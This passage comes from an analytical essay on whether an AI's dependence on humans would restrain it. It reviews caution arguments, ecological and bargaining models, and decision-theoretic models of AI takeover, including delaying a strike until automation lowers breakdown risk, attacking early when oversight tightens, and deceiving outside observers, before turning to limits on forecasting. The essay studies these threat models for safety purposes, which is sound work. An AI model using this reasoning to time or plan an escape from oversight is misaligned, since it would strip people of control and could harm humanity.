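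Heninger's reliance on detection also has a weakness, because if companies automate chip-making and power plants for profit, an AI can acquire and test the skills openly without arousing suspicion. His argument is therefore strongest as a reason to doubt that a competent AI that still needs people would carry out a sudden massacre. It applies less well to a careless AI, which might seize data centres and power plants, cause a catastrophe, and only later find that nobody was left to make repairs.

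### Caution about the unknown

Neyer's and Heninger's arguments weaken once an AI no longer needs people. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an online essay, gives a reason for caution that might last longer. It starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. A machine that controls a factory and aims only to maximise output might heat the nearby river as far as physics allows, because the river's temperature is not part of its objective.

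The essay replies that this is likely only if the machine knows its environment perfectly. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and could use the whole solar system to do so, might hesitate because of undiscovered physics, or because a distant civilisation might detect the power output and destroy it. It would first try to learn more, avoid irreversible steps, and make paperclips only from resources it was sure it could spare.

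This argument does not assume that the AI needs anyone. But the essay concedes that an AI's caution probably does not make human survival any more likely, because the AI could store human DNA and regard our extinction as reversible, even though the people who died would not come back. A cautious AI protects the options that matter for its own goals, and those need not include keeping particular people alive.

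A critic objected that the essay did not show why caution would be the best policy, or why searching for information would not itself lead to extremes. Its author answered that textbook optimisation lets a system try any value and then go back, but some real-world states are impossible to leave. If the Earth fell into a black hole, nobody could restore it. The author concluded that an agent should build its model of the world from a few safe experiments, but admitted that the rest of the case, that extreme values tend to be harder to reverse, was a hunch.

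Another reader thought that caution would favour taking control first. A better telescope would help the AI look for hidden dangers, but building one might use up a good part of the Earth's resources, and the AI would want to be sure that humans could not shut it down in the meantime. If it gained an unbreakable hold over the Earth without killing anyone, it would have plenty of time to decide whether killing people would be a mistake. It could try to show distant watchers a false picture of a peaceful human world. The reader added that an agent that fears an imaginary observer can justify any action by imagining one who will punish everything else.

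A cautious AI might also lose to a reckless one. One commenter predicted that an AI desperate enough not to check its plans would crush careful AIs and careful humans, unless the careful ones had first become strong enough to protect everybody. Neyer might expect the reckless AI to destroy itself. Hobson ridiculed relying on this, arguing that the twentieth AI would learn from the wreckage of the previous nineteen. Even an AI that eventually destroys itself can do great harm first.

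*AGI is likely to be cautious* also suggests that an AI only slightly more intelligent than people may not be very cautious until it has improved itself. Such an AI would probably still depend on humans, so it might be least careful when it had most to lose by harming them.

### What machines need from the planet

The scientist James Lovelock, known for the Gaia hypothesis that life helps to regulate the Earth, hoped that a shared interest in the climate would keep the peace between humans and "cyborgs", his term for intelligent machines that have designed and built themselves. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, adapted from his book *Novacene*, Lovelock (2020) expected these machines to need organic life, including humans, to keep the planet cool as the sun heats it. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* quotes his suggestion that their era might become "one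 of the most peaceful ages of the Earth".

Lovelock wrote only that the machines would need us "initially at least". He thought they would probably see humans as humans see plants, and might display live people as Kew Gardens displays plants. The shared interest in a cool planet also gives machines a reason to protect living things in general, but not necessarily people. Forests and algae can help to cool the planet without people, who currently warm it by burning fuel. A machine that wanted a cool Earth might therefore protect forests and restrict people.

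Remmelt Ellen and the systems theorist Forrest Landry also start from what machines physically need, but their theory, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Melting silicon for chips takes more than 1,400 °C, and the finished chips run best at low temperatures, while the human body must always stay within a narrow temperature range. In its strongest form, their conclusion is that a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem would, over the long term, make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and that it is impossible in principle to build one that would not.

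The mechanism is natural selection, so it does not require the AI to plan any harm. A self-sufficient AI would consist of many components it kept changing and replacing. Some would happen to alter their surroundings in ways that led to more components of the same kind, and these would spread whatever goals the AI had. Conditions would drift towards what hardware needs, such as air with little oxygen or water. Ellen argues that safety checks could not prevent this, because they catch only the effects they can measure, and the harmful variants they miss continue to spread. Landry estimates that this process would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years.

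Critics accept that the pressure exists but doubt that it must decide the outcome. They argue that machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that a culture can resist an incentive for many generations, as India's Hindu majority has done by declining to eat cattle. Ellen replies that some machines would always stay on Earth, just as an invasive species does not collectively leave Australia. He also points out that cattle need almost the same environment as people, while machines would not. Ellen disputes the suggestion that an AI could use many independent safeguards, arguing that these work for stable systems such as aircraft but not for machinery that keeps redesigning itself.

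Ellen and Landry give a plausible reason to expect danger, but they do not prove that it is inevitable. Even if nobody can control every side effect of a machine ecosystem, the uncontrolled ones would not necessarily make the planet lifeless. Their theory also applies only to machines that no longer need people, so it does not contradict Neyer about the period when machines still do. The dispute with Lovelock depends on how much the needs of machines and humans overlap, because an AI that took excellent care of its own environment would protect people by accident only if the overlap was large.

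Another argument from ecology is that most species cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another, even when their interests conflict. People protect bees because pollination is hard to replace, and gelada monkeys tolerate Ethiopian wolves, which wander among the monkeys' young but hunt rodents. Swimmers keep away from jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. On this view, greater capability makes extermination easier, but it also makes avoidance and cooperation easier, so there is no reason to expect extermination to become more common.

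Those who make this argument admit that human indifference has been terrible for many rainforest species, and that an AI might farm people as humans farm animals. The rainforest is the more worrying comparison if the AI wants the land and energy that people use. The bees and the wolves are safe because what they offer is hard to replace, but it may become easier to replace. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the example of the single-celled *Monocercomonoides*. Mitochondria help power almost all complex cells, but this organism lost its own after acquiring another way to do the work it needed from them.

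### From caution to kindness

Neyer's argument fails at its last step, from protecting what an AI depends on to being kind to humans. An AI that needs electricity has a reason to keep the power plant running. As long as only people can run the plant, the AI also has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working. But it could do that without leaving them free, making them comfortable, or caring for people who don't work there.

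Mohseni shows the gap in a bargaining model. An AI and humanity divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share *x*. Without human help, the AI would achieve only a fraction θ of what it could achieve with it, so θ is 0 if it depends on people completely and 1 if it does not need them. Humans need a share *x̄* to keep working, and a share *xₕ* to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources, because their help is worth no more than that to it. Both sides can therefore gain only if

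θ < 1 − (the larger of *x̄* and *xₕ*)

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before. Suppose also that a tenth is enough to keep people working. Both sides can then gain as long as θ is below 75%, but an AI with almost all the bargaining power would offer people only that tenth. If people would lose 60% of their former well-being in a conflict, they would accept the offer and end up with about 52% of that well-being, even if the AI would lose four-fifths of its output without them.

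Mohseni also proves that a group of workers gains nothing from being needed if the AI can get the same help from other, identical groups. Each group then receives only what it would have had if bargaining had failed. Neyer argued that an AI would keep humans because they are cheap and abundant, but those same qualities leave suppliers in a poor position to ask for good treatment. People can also gain leverage from being able to harm the AI, but a given amount of harm matters less as the AI's output grows, and the AI would be better off without a relationship that rests on this threat alone.

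Natural selection might still favour helpful AIs, even if none of them reasoned as Neyer expects. Lo and Zhao model families of AIs that share software and hardware and can therefore all fail together. An AI can spend a fraction *c* of its resources on helping humans, or use everything for its own growth. In each generation, a shared failure happens with probability *p*. Afterwards, people restore a helpful AI with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. If people give no other rewards, selection favours this proportion of helpful behaviour:

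*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *R*) / (2*s* − 1)

*R* is the family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what humans can do for it. A negative result means selection favours no help, and a result above 1 means it favours help all the time. The table assumes a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%.

| How often people correctly restore helpful AIs (*s*) | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to humans (*R*) | Helpful behaviour that selection favours |
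|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

In the third row, the AIs depend on people entirely, but people make enough mistakes that an AI does better by being selfish. If people restored helpful and selfish AIs equally often, no degree of dependence would favour helpfulness, because helping would burden an AI without giving it any advantage over its rivals. In the last row, people make no mistakes, but the AIs can repair themselves just well enough that they no longer gain overall by helping.

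The model does support a weaker version of Neyer's claim. If AIs cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population leaves them less able to recover from each failure, and their harmful influence shrinks too. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such AIs cannot drive humans to extinction, although they may still help too little for the human population to grow.

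## When dependence makes restraint rational: decision models

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection over many generations determines whether AIs help people, and no individual AI makes that decision. A single AI that could estimate its own prospects could more directly compare how long it would expect to last under human control with how long it would expect to last without that control. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI that cares only about its own task would do better to take over.

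His AI earns a reward *r* in every time step that it runs. In each step there is a probability *p* that people will switch it off permanently. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor *g* between 0 and 1, so a patient AI has a *g* close to 1. The AI can take over at a one-time loss *C*, which covers the resources it uses up and the damage it suffers. After that nobody can switch it off.

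If the AI cooperates for ever, its chance of still running after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. The value of cooperating is therefore

*r* + *g*(1 − *p*)*r* + *g*²(1 − *p*)²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*))

If it takes over at once, it pays *C*, earns nothing in that step, and collects *r* in every later one:

−*C* + *gr* + *g*²*r* + … = *gr* / (1 − *g*) − *C*

With *r* = 1, *g* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore gains by taking over whenever *C* is below 48.75, which is almost the full expected value of cooperating.

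A less patient AI would take over only at a much lower cost. At *g* = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown in each step, the highest cost it would accept is 3.74. At *g* = 0.5, it would not take over even at zero cost, despite a 50% chance of shutdown in each step. Waiting never helps in this model because the cost and the chance of shutdown stay the same, so the AI should take over immediately or not at all.

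Saklakov then lets people respond by either trusting the AI or trying to shut it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, trusting it invites an attack, so he concludes that no stable peace is possible. If it would lose by taking over, peace can last, provided people know this. He expects a powerful misaligned AI with long-term goals to "default to a confrontational strategy".

The model gives weaker support for that forecast than Saklakov suggests. He says that almost every possible goal would lead an AI to remove the threat of shutdown, which is a stronger claim than Turner and colleagues proved. In the four-state example of their theorem, a quarter of the goals favour shutting down. Takeover also leaves the AI worse off in four of the six examples in Saklakov's table. He also assumes that every takeover succeeds and that nothing breaks afterwards, so an AI that drove away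 its power engineers would suffer a single loss and then run for ever.

### Adding the risk of breaking down

A small extension of the model, which does not appear in Saklakov's paper, adds the missing hazard. Suppose that after a takeover the AI has a probability *q* of breaking down beyond repair in each step. Its chance of still running after *t* steps is then (1 − *q*)ᵗ. If *x* = *g*(1 − *q*) and *r* = 1, taking over is worth

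*x* + *x*² + *x*³ + … − *C* = *x* / (1 − *x*) − *C*

With *g* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01 as before, a takeover that loses the AI only one step's reward beats cooperation only if *q* is below about 0.0096. Without that loss, the threshold would equal *p*. Dependence therefore deters this AI only while operating without humans is riskier than operating under them.

The table shows how the limit on *q* changes with the chance of shutdown, again for *g* = 0.99.

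| Chance of shutdown per step (*p*) | Value of cooperating | Takeover pays if *q* is below (*C* = 0) | Takeover pays if *q* is below (*C* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 0.09% | never pays |
| 1% | 50.3 | 0.96% | 0.64% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 8.9% | 4.0% |

An AI that people mostly leave alone has a lot to lose by breaking with them, but one that expects them to switch it off soon will break away even if it expects to last only a short time without them. The AI in the last row, if it lost nothing in the takeover itself, would take over even if it expected to break down after about eleven steps.

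The hazard *q* depends on what the AI does with people after it takes over. It would be very high after the kind of massacre that AI Impacts considers suicidal, but might be low if the AI kept the engineers at work.

Adding *q* to the model also changes the effect of patience. In Saklakov's model, a far-sighted AI is the most dangerous because it has the most future to protect from shutdown. But if *p* is 1% and *q* is 5%, an AI that looks further ahead loses more by leaving its repairers. In a free takeover, an AI with *g* = 0.9 loses about 3 units of value, and an AI with *g* = 0.99 loses about 34.

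Greater capability might raise *r*, but a higher *r* multiplies the value of both choices, so it doesn't change which is better when *C*, the fixed cost of takeover, is zero. Mohseni finds a similar result in the bargaining model, where capability increases the AI's gains from cooperating and from going alone in the same proportion. When *C* is above zero, a higher *r* makes it less of a deterrent. Capability probably matters most through *q*, because an AI that is better at engineering is less likely to break down when it operates alone.

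### Waiting until people are less necessary

So *q* is unlikely to stay the same for long, though forecasters disagree about how fast it could fall. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it may never happen. If *q* is 5% now and *p* is still 1%, a free takeover is worth only about 15.8, while cooperating for ever has an expected value of 50.25. An AI that had to choose between taking over now and never doing so would therefore cooperate.

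Now suppose it knows that after 20 more steps of automation *q* will fall to 0.1%. A takeover at that point would be worth about 90. The AI could cooperate until then, earn about 16.6 on average, and take over if people had not already switched it off. With *y* = *g*(1 − *p*) = 0.9801, this plan is worth

(1 − *y*²⁰) / (1 − *y*) + *y*²⁰ × 90 ≈ 16.6 + 60.2 = 76.8

It is much better than either taking over now or cooperating for ever. It would still be better even if the AI could take over now and carry on automating alone, with *q* falling on the same schedule. That option is worth only about 37.6, because the AI would probably break down before it finished.

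A longer wait would not make the AI's restraint permanent. If *q* took 100 steps to fall, cooperating until then and then taking over would be worth 55.6, which is still more than 50.25. When *q* falls, the AI chooses between about 90 and about 50, however long it has waited. In this model, dependence delays the takeover, and would prevent it only if *q* never fell far enough below *p* to offset what the AI loses by taking over.

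IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that behaves this way, gathering resources and trust over a long period and making people critically dependent on it before it acts. In the extended model, this strategy would also lower *p*, because people who could not manage without the AI would hesitate to switch it off. If *p* fell to 0.1% along with *q*, cooperating would be worth 91 and taking over 90, so the AI would have no reason to strike, though this would not reassure people who wanted to be able to switch it off.

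People might also foresee the shift in power. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies theories of war to conflicts between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He argues that a side that expects to become weaker has a reason to attack early, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The stronger side may foresee this and attack first.

In the extended model, alarm among humans would raise *p*. At 10% per step, the AI would still wait, and people would have an 88% chance of shutting it down in the 20 steps before it became independent. At 11%, waiting those 20 steps would be worth 14.9 to the AI and a rushed takeover 15.8, so it would strike before it was ready. Firm oversight could therefore work very well up to a point but provoke an attack beyond it, and in reality nobody would know where that point was.

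### Building industry away from Earth

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies to Saklakov that an AI could escape human control without fighting people. It could cooperate with them while it built its own industry in space, which would reduce its dependence on them. Machines do not need breathable air or a mild climate. On Mars they could get carbon, hydrogen and oxygen from carbon dioxide and water ice, and the rocks there plausibly contain the metals and nuclear fuel they would need.

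The move would happen in stages. Early bases would import precision components, special tools and spare parts from Earth, and later ones would make more of these themselves. Potapov thinks the project could take several decades to a century, with much better robots than exist today.

He argues that this possibility changes every term in Saklakov's comparison. An early attack would do the AI serious harm because it would cut the bases off from their suppliers. Cooperation would bring a higher reward at each step, since the AI could use the Earth's factories and capital. The chance of shutdown would fall as more of its machinery moved out of reach. A more patient AI would then have more reason to cooperate, and cooperation would be the quicker route to independence.

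Potapov makes this argument only in words. He says that a variable for the AI's degree of dependence could make it formal, but he does not add one, so he does not work out how quickly *p* would fall or how the AI's chance of breaking down would change at the same time. In the extended model, the result depends on which falls first. Once *q* has reached 0.1%, an AI that would lose nothing in the takeover itself will stay peaceful only if *p* is below about 0.11%.

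This gives some support to Potapov's preference for space. Robots that run factories on Earth would lower *q* but leave the AI within reach of people who could switch it off. A self-sufficient base on Mars would lower both hazards, because people would find it hard to shut down. But automating factories on Earth is likely to be much easier than building such a base, so an AI could pass through the dangerous stage before it had a working base anywhere else.

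Potapov argues that an AI would have less reason to turn on people after it became independent, because much of the pressure towards conflict comes from its need for the Earth and its fear of shutdown, and both would fade. He does not claim that the AI would be kind. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the Earth's resources as well as the sun's. This is a problem for Potapov's argument because indifference does not depend on fear or need. An AI on Mars might have less reason to attack people in self-defence but still have just as much use for the Earth's resources.

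He also accepts that people may be unable to promise lasting cooperation, and that an AI may be unable to prove it will not exploit them. He suggests people could set conditions on the AI's access to critical supplies while it still needed them. This would give people some influence early on, but the project is designed to make those supplies unnecessary.

### Takeovers that might fail

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on assuming that AIs could take over very easily, and in many different ways. The choice becomes more complicated if they could fail. If a takeover attempt succeeds with probability *s* and failure ends in shutdown, the attempt's value is *s* × *x* / (1 − *x*) − *C*. If nothing breaks afterwards and *C* is zero, an AI with *g* = 0.99 needs a 51% chance of success for takeover to be the better choice when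 *p* is 1%. The required chance rises to 92% when *p* is 0.1% and falls to 17% when *p* is 5%.

These figures assume a risk-neutral AI, which maximises its average reward. A risk-averse AI has a concave utility function, so it values each extra unit of reward less than the one before. Suppose people guarantee an AI 50 units, while a takeover attempt would bring it 99 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. A risk-neutral AI would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 51%, while an AI whose utility is the square root of its reward would need a chance above 71%.

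Risk aversion favours cooperation with humans only if confronting them is the riskier choice. In Saklakov's original model, the takeover is certain to work, while living under humans is risky because they might switch the AI off at any time. A risk-averse AI would therefore give up more than 48.75 to take over.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes to make use of that case by training AIs to be risk-averse about resources and then paying them to cooperate. It recommends a utility function of the form

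*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth and *α* measures how risk-averse it is. With *α* = 0.01 per dollar, the AI values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $38, as Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, calculate. The AI's attitude to a given gamble stays the same as it grows richer.

This utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns. Square-root utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize will always tempt the AI to try taking over. If taking over brought 5,000 units instead of 99, the AI in the earlier example would give up its guaranteed 50 for any chance of success above 10%.

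Forethought considers an AI that gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Successful takeover has a utility of almost 1, so the AI will cooperate for a payment *w* if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*w*)) > 0.5

This requires only about $393. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want 98% of the universe. The table applies the same calculation to other beliefs the AI might have.

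| Chance that people pay | Chance that takeover succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 99.9% | 99% | $471 |
| 90% | 95% | no amount is enough |

A small payment is enough to keep even a strong AI from attempting a takeover, as long as it is slightly more confident of being paid than of succeeding. Once it thinks a takeover is the more likely of the two, no payment works. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may be in this second situation, and hopes that people can first use deals with weaker AIs to learn how to make the more powerful ones safe.

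Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it than accept a 51% chance of $394. Forethought also warns that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct, to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future. One critic thinks the proposal conflicts with the goals a good AI should have, because an AI that wanted to solve the alignment problem would sometimes have to risk resources.

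The training would also have to affect choices that nobody can safely rehearse, such as whether to take a chance at ruling the world. Developers can offer an AI small gambles, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* begins to test whether the AI's caution about those carries over to much larger ones.

### Promises that both sides can believe

People could also change the AI's choice by promising to switch it off less often. If they reduced *p* to 0.1% in Saklakov's model, the AI would take over only if the cost were below about 8. If they promised never to switch it off, and it believed them, it would have no reason to take over, because cooperating would be worth 100 and taking over at most 99. But people would then have given up the off switch. They could instead keep *p* at 1% and roughly double the AI's reward for each step of cooperation.

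Either promise works only if the AI believes it. Forethought points out that developers control nearly everything an AI sees and may often test it with fake offers. A payment due many years ahead is even harder to trust, since society may have changed radically by then. Forethought suggests that companies should pay AIs reliably from the start, and that charitable trusts or legal rights to own property could make the promise more credible. Small payments are easier to trust because the AI will know that people can easily afford them.

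Goldstein explains why a deal might fail even though both sides would gain from it. Suppose humans and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources they are fighting over. Each side can expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%, and no split can satisfy them both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind.

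The AI would also have to convince people that it would keep the agreement after *q* had fallen, when breaking it would be much more attractive. Goldstein adds that an agreement about the off switch is especially difficult, because whichever side gives way becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

### When the AI does not know how dependent it is

All these calculations assume that the AI knows its own hazards. Neyer assumes the opposite, that an AI cannot tell exactly what it depends on, and he expects this to make it gentle. In the extended model, however, such uncertainty can still lead an AI to take over. Suppose *p* is 1% and the AI thinks that *q* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. A free takeover is worth about 90 in the good case and 15.8 in the bad one, and the average of 52.9 is higher than the 50.25 it would get by cooperating. A risk-neutral AI would therefore take over, despite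 an even chance of ending up much worse off than if it had cooperated.

The AI would stay cooperative if it knew that *q* was 2.55%, the average of the two possibilities, because taking over would then be worth only 27.4. Uncertainty makes takeover more attractive here because the long life in the good case outweighs the short one in the bad case.

The AI could do better by finding out which case it was in. If it could learn this immediately, and take over only in the good case, its prospects would be worth about 70. It would wait up to 100 steps for the answer. Because it doesn't know which case it is in, the AI has a strong reason to study power stations and supply chains before it acts. *AGI is likely to be cautious* predicts this kind of caution, but what the AI learned might lead it to take over.

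Nobody knows what *p*, *q*, *C* or *s* would be for a real AI, or even how long a step should be, so the numbers in these examples are not forecasts. Saklakov also doubts that people could reliably check whether a particular AI would gain by taking over. He cites proofs that the planning problems involved can be too hard for any computer to solve in general. However, these proofs cover worst cases, and an actual AI might be easier to analyse.

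The models also leave out other AIs. A rival might seize control first, which would also end an AI's life under humans. This risk would have the same effect as a higher *p*, making waiting less attractive. An AI willing to wait decades for independence might act much sooner if it thought a competitor would not wait.

A real AI also might not weigh its future in this way. Training might give it a habit of obeying people that did not depend on calculating its chances, or a habit of grabbing resources even when this put its own survival at risk. In either case, we could not predict what it would do from *p* and *q* alone.

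## Limits on prediction and control that intelligence cannot remove

Greater capability probably lowers *q*, the chance in each step that an AI will break down beyond repair without people. How far *q* could fall depends on whether an AI that knows how to keep itself running also has the means to do so, and on whether there are breakdowns that no agent could foresee or prevent.

### Capability without power

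The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people confuse capability with power when they talk about "intelligence". They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools.

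Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely. They doubt that greater capability must bring greater power, because operators can give each system only the access its job requires, audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset threshold. Learning in the real world is also slow when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero needed only hours of self-play, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement.

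Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that it is a fallacy to assume a machine will gain unlimited power over physical resources and institutions just because it calculates better than people.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it shows only that an AI needs more than capability to gain power. Companies might provide what is missing by giving AIs control of factories because this is profitable. The comparison with prehistoric people also supports the view that capability can lead to power, since people invented the tools that made them powerful, and a capable AI could invent tools too.

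Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI will far outperform people who use AI. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think these tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance affects the results so much that people already perform close to the best possible level.

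One reply is that a few humans already do things that most people would think impossible. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives examples. The artist Stephen Wiltshire spent 20 minutes in a helicopter over New York, then made a 19-foot drawing of the city with the right number of floors and windows. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a telephone. The drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán ran his business from prison.

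Readers pointed out that a camera can do much of what Wiltshire did, and that surrender is often sensible for robbers surrounded by police. Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribes and a brother to manage things outside. One reader offered a better example in Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards by talking to them and had them carry messages to a terrorist group. By this reader's account, he stayed in prison because he depended on the group to get him out, and it was planning to assassinate the Tsar and did not want an escape to interfere.

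Another reader thought the real difference would be one agent with all these talents that could run many copies of itself. We have no human example to show how much power that would bring. But even this agent could use only the information available to it, which may not be enough to answer some questions about the future.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Heninger and Johnson argue that no real agent can measure positions exactly, and that in a chaotic system even a tiny measurement error soon ruins the forecast. They are replying to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty.

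Suppose that a forecaster's initial error is *d* and that errors grow at a rate *L*. After a time *t*, the error is

*d* × e^(*Lt*)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches *a*, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/*L*) × ln(*a*/*d*)

If errors double every day, *L* is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. A forecaster who measures temperature to within 0.01 °C and can tolerate an error of 5 °C can predict about nine days ahead. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add about ten days, and ones a million times more accurate would add about twenty. Heninger and Johnson describe these as only logarithmic returns. They note that weather forecasts seem to have improved linearly, and guess that this is because exponentially more computing power has gone into a problem that gets exponentially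 harder.

A more intelligent agent could reduce *d* by designing better instruments, or raise *a* by finding a plan that tolerates larger errors. It could not change the growth rate *L* just by thinking harder, because *L* is a property of the system it is observing.

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula holds only while both the initial error and the tolerable error are very small. Prediction may be even more limited in some systems. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that fluids with motions of many sizes have a fixed prediction horizon that better measurement cannot extend at all.

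His idea works because small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In the standard theory that Valadão and colleagues use, an eddy half as wide takes about 63% as long. Suppose the largest eddies turn over in a time *T₀*, and an error spreads from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide in the turnover time of the wider ones. The time an error needs to climb from the very smallest eddies to the largest is then

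*T₀* × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = *T₀* / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 × *T₀*

These infinitely many steps take a finite total time. If the largest eddies took five days to turn over, an error in eddies a thousandth of their width would reach them in 13.4 days, and an error in eddies a millionth of their width would reach them in 13.5. Measuring a thousand times more finely would gain the forecaster about three hours instead of ten days.

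No instrument could eliminate the smallest errors, because molecules always move at random. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) reports that, in a simplified model of turbulence, random molecular motion alone randomises the largest flows within a few turnover times. The result still needs confirming for the full equations of fluid motion. Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025) add in *Beyond chaos* that nobody has yet observed the immediate effects in a laboratory flow.

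An agent could still forecast probabilities. For example, anyone with the weather records can estimate how often it rains in Paris in a given month, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon next year. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting such statistics. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

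### Whether two weeks is the true limit

Meteorologists have long thought that detailed weather forecasts cannot be accurate beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program that learned to forecast from past weather. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. They then adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

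The adjustments to the starting conditions were about as large as the usual errors in weather measurements, yet they reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still had some skill at 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the later weather. Vonich and Hakim wanted to show that starting conditions exist from which a month-long forecast would work. But their adjustments to the starting conditions might also have worked by compensating for GraphCast's faults. The same adjusted conditions reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, a program from Huawei.

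Vonich and Hakim examined this problem in a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted GraphCast to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Adjusting GraphCast separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87%. A program that can be adjusted this much can match a particular fortnight without representing the atmosphere any better. Vonich and Hakim now say that this makes them less certain that their month-long forecasts are evidence of a longer true limit on prediction.

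Another reason for doubt is that AI weather programs seem to lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. In real turbulence, the smallest errors should grow fastest. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that this rapid growth is missing from AI forecasts because the training data leave out small, fast motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Error growth in the one-hour version was much closer to that in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

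Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Programs given only the slow variables predicted them about seven times more accurately than programs given all the variables. They could also run the system backwards with some success, which should be practically impossible because small errors grow extremely fast when a calculation tries to undo friction. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer weather programs and found that they also fail to reproduce the fast early growth of tiny errors. Such programs are useful for forecasting, but researchers cannot use them to determine how predictable the atmosphere is.

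AI weather models have disproved a different supposed limit. By an earlier estimate, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data. Current AI models use about 40 years of data and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, and can apply what they learn from one region to another. People had taken the estimate as a limit on any forecast made from past records, but it largely reflected the limits of one method.

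### What a controller cannot suppress

An agent that foresees trouble also needs a way to respond to it. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Suppose a cooling plant can develop twelve different faults, and that the same response to two different faults always leads to two different results. If the controller has only three responses, it must use at least one of them for four or more faults, and those faults will lead to at least four different results. In general,

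number of possible results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

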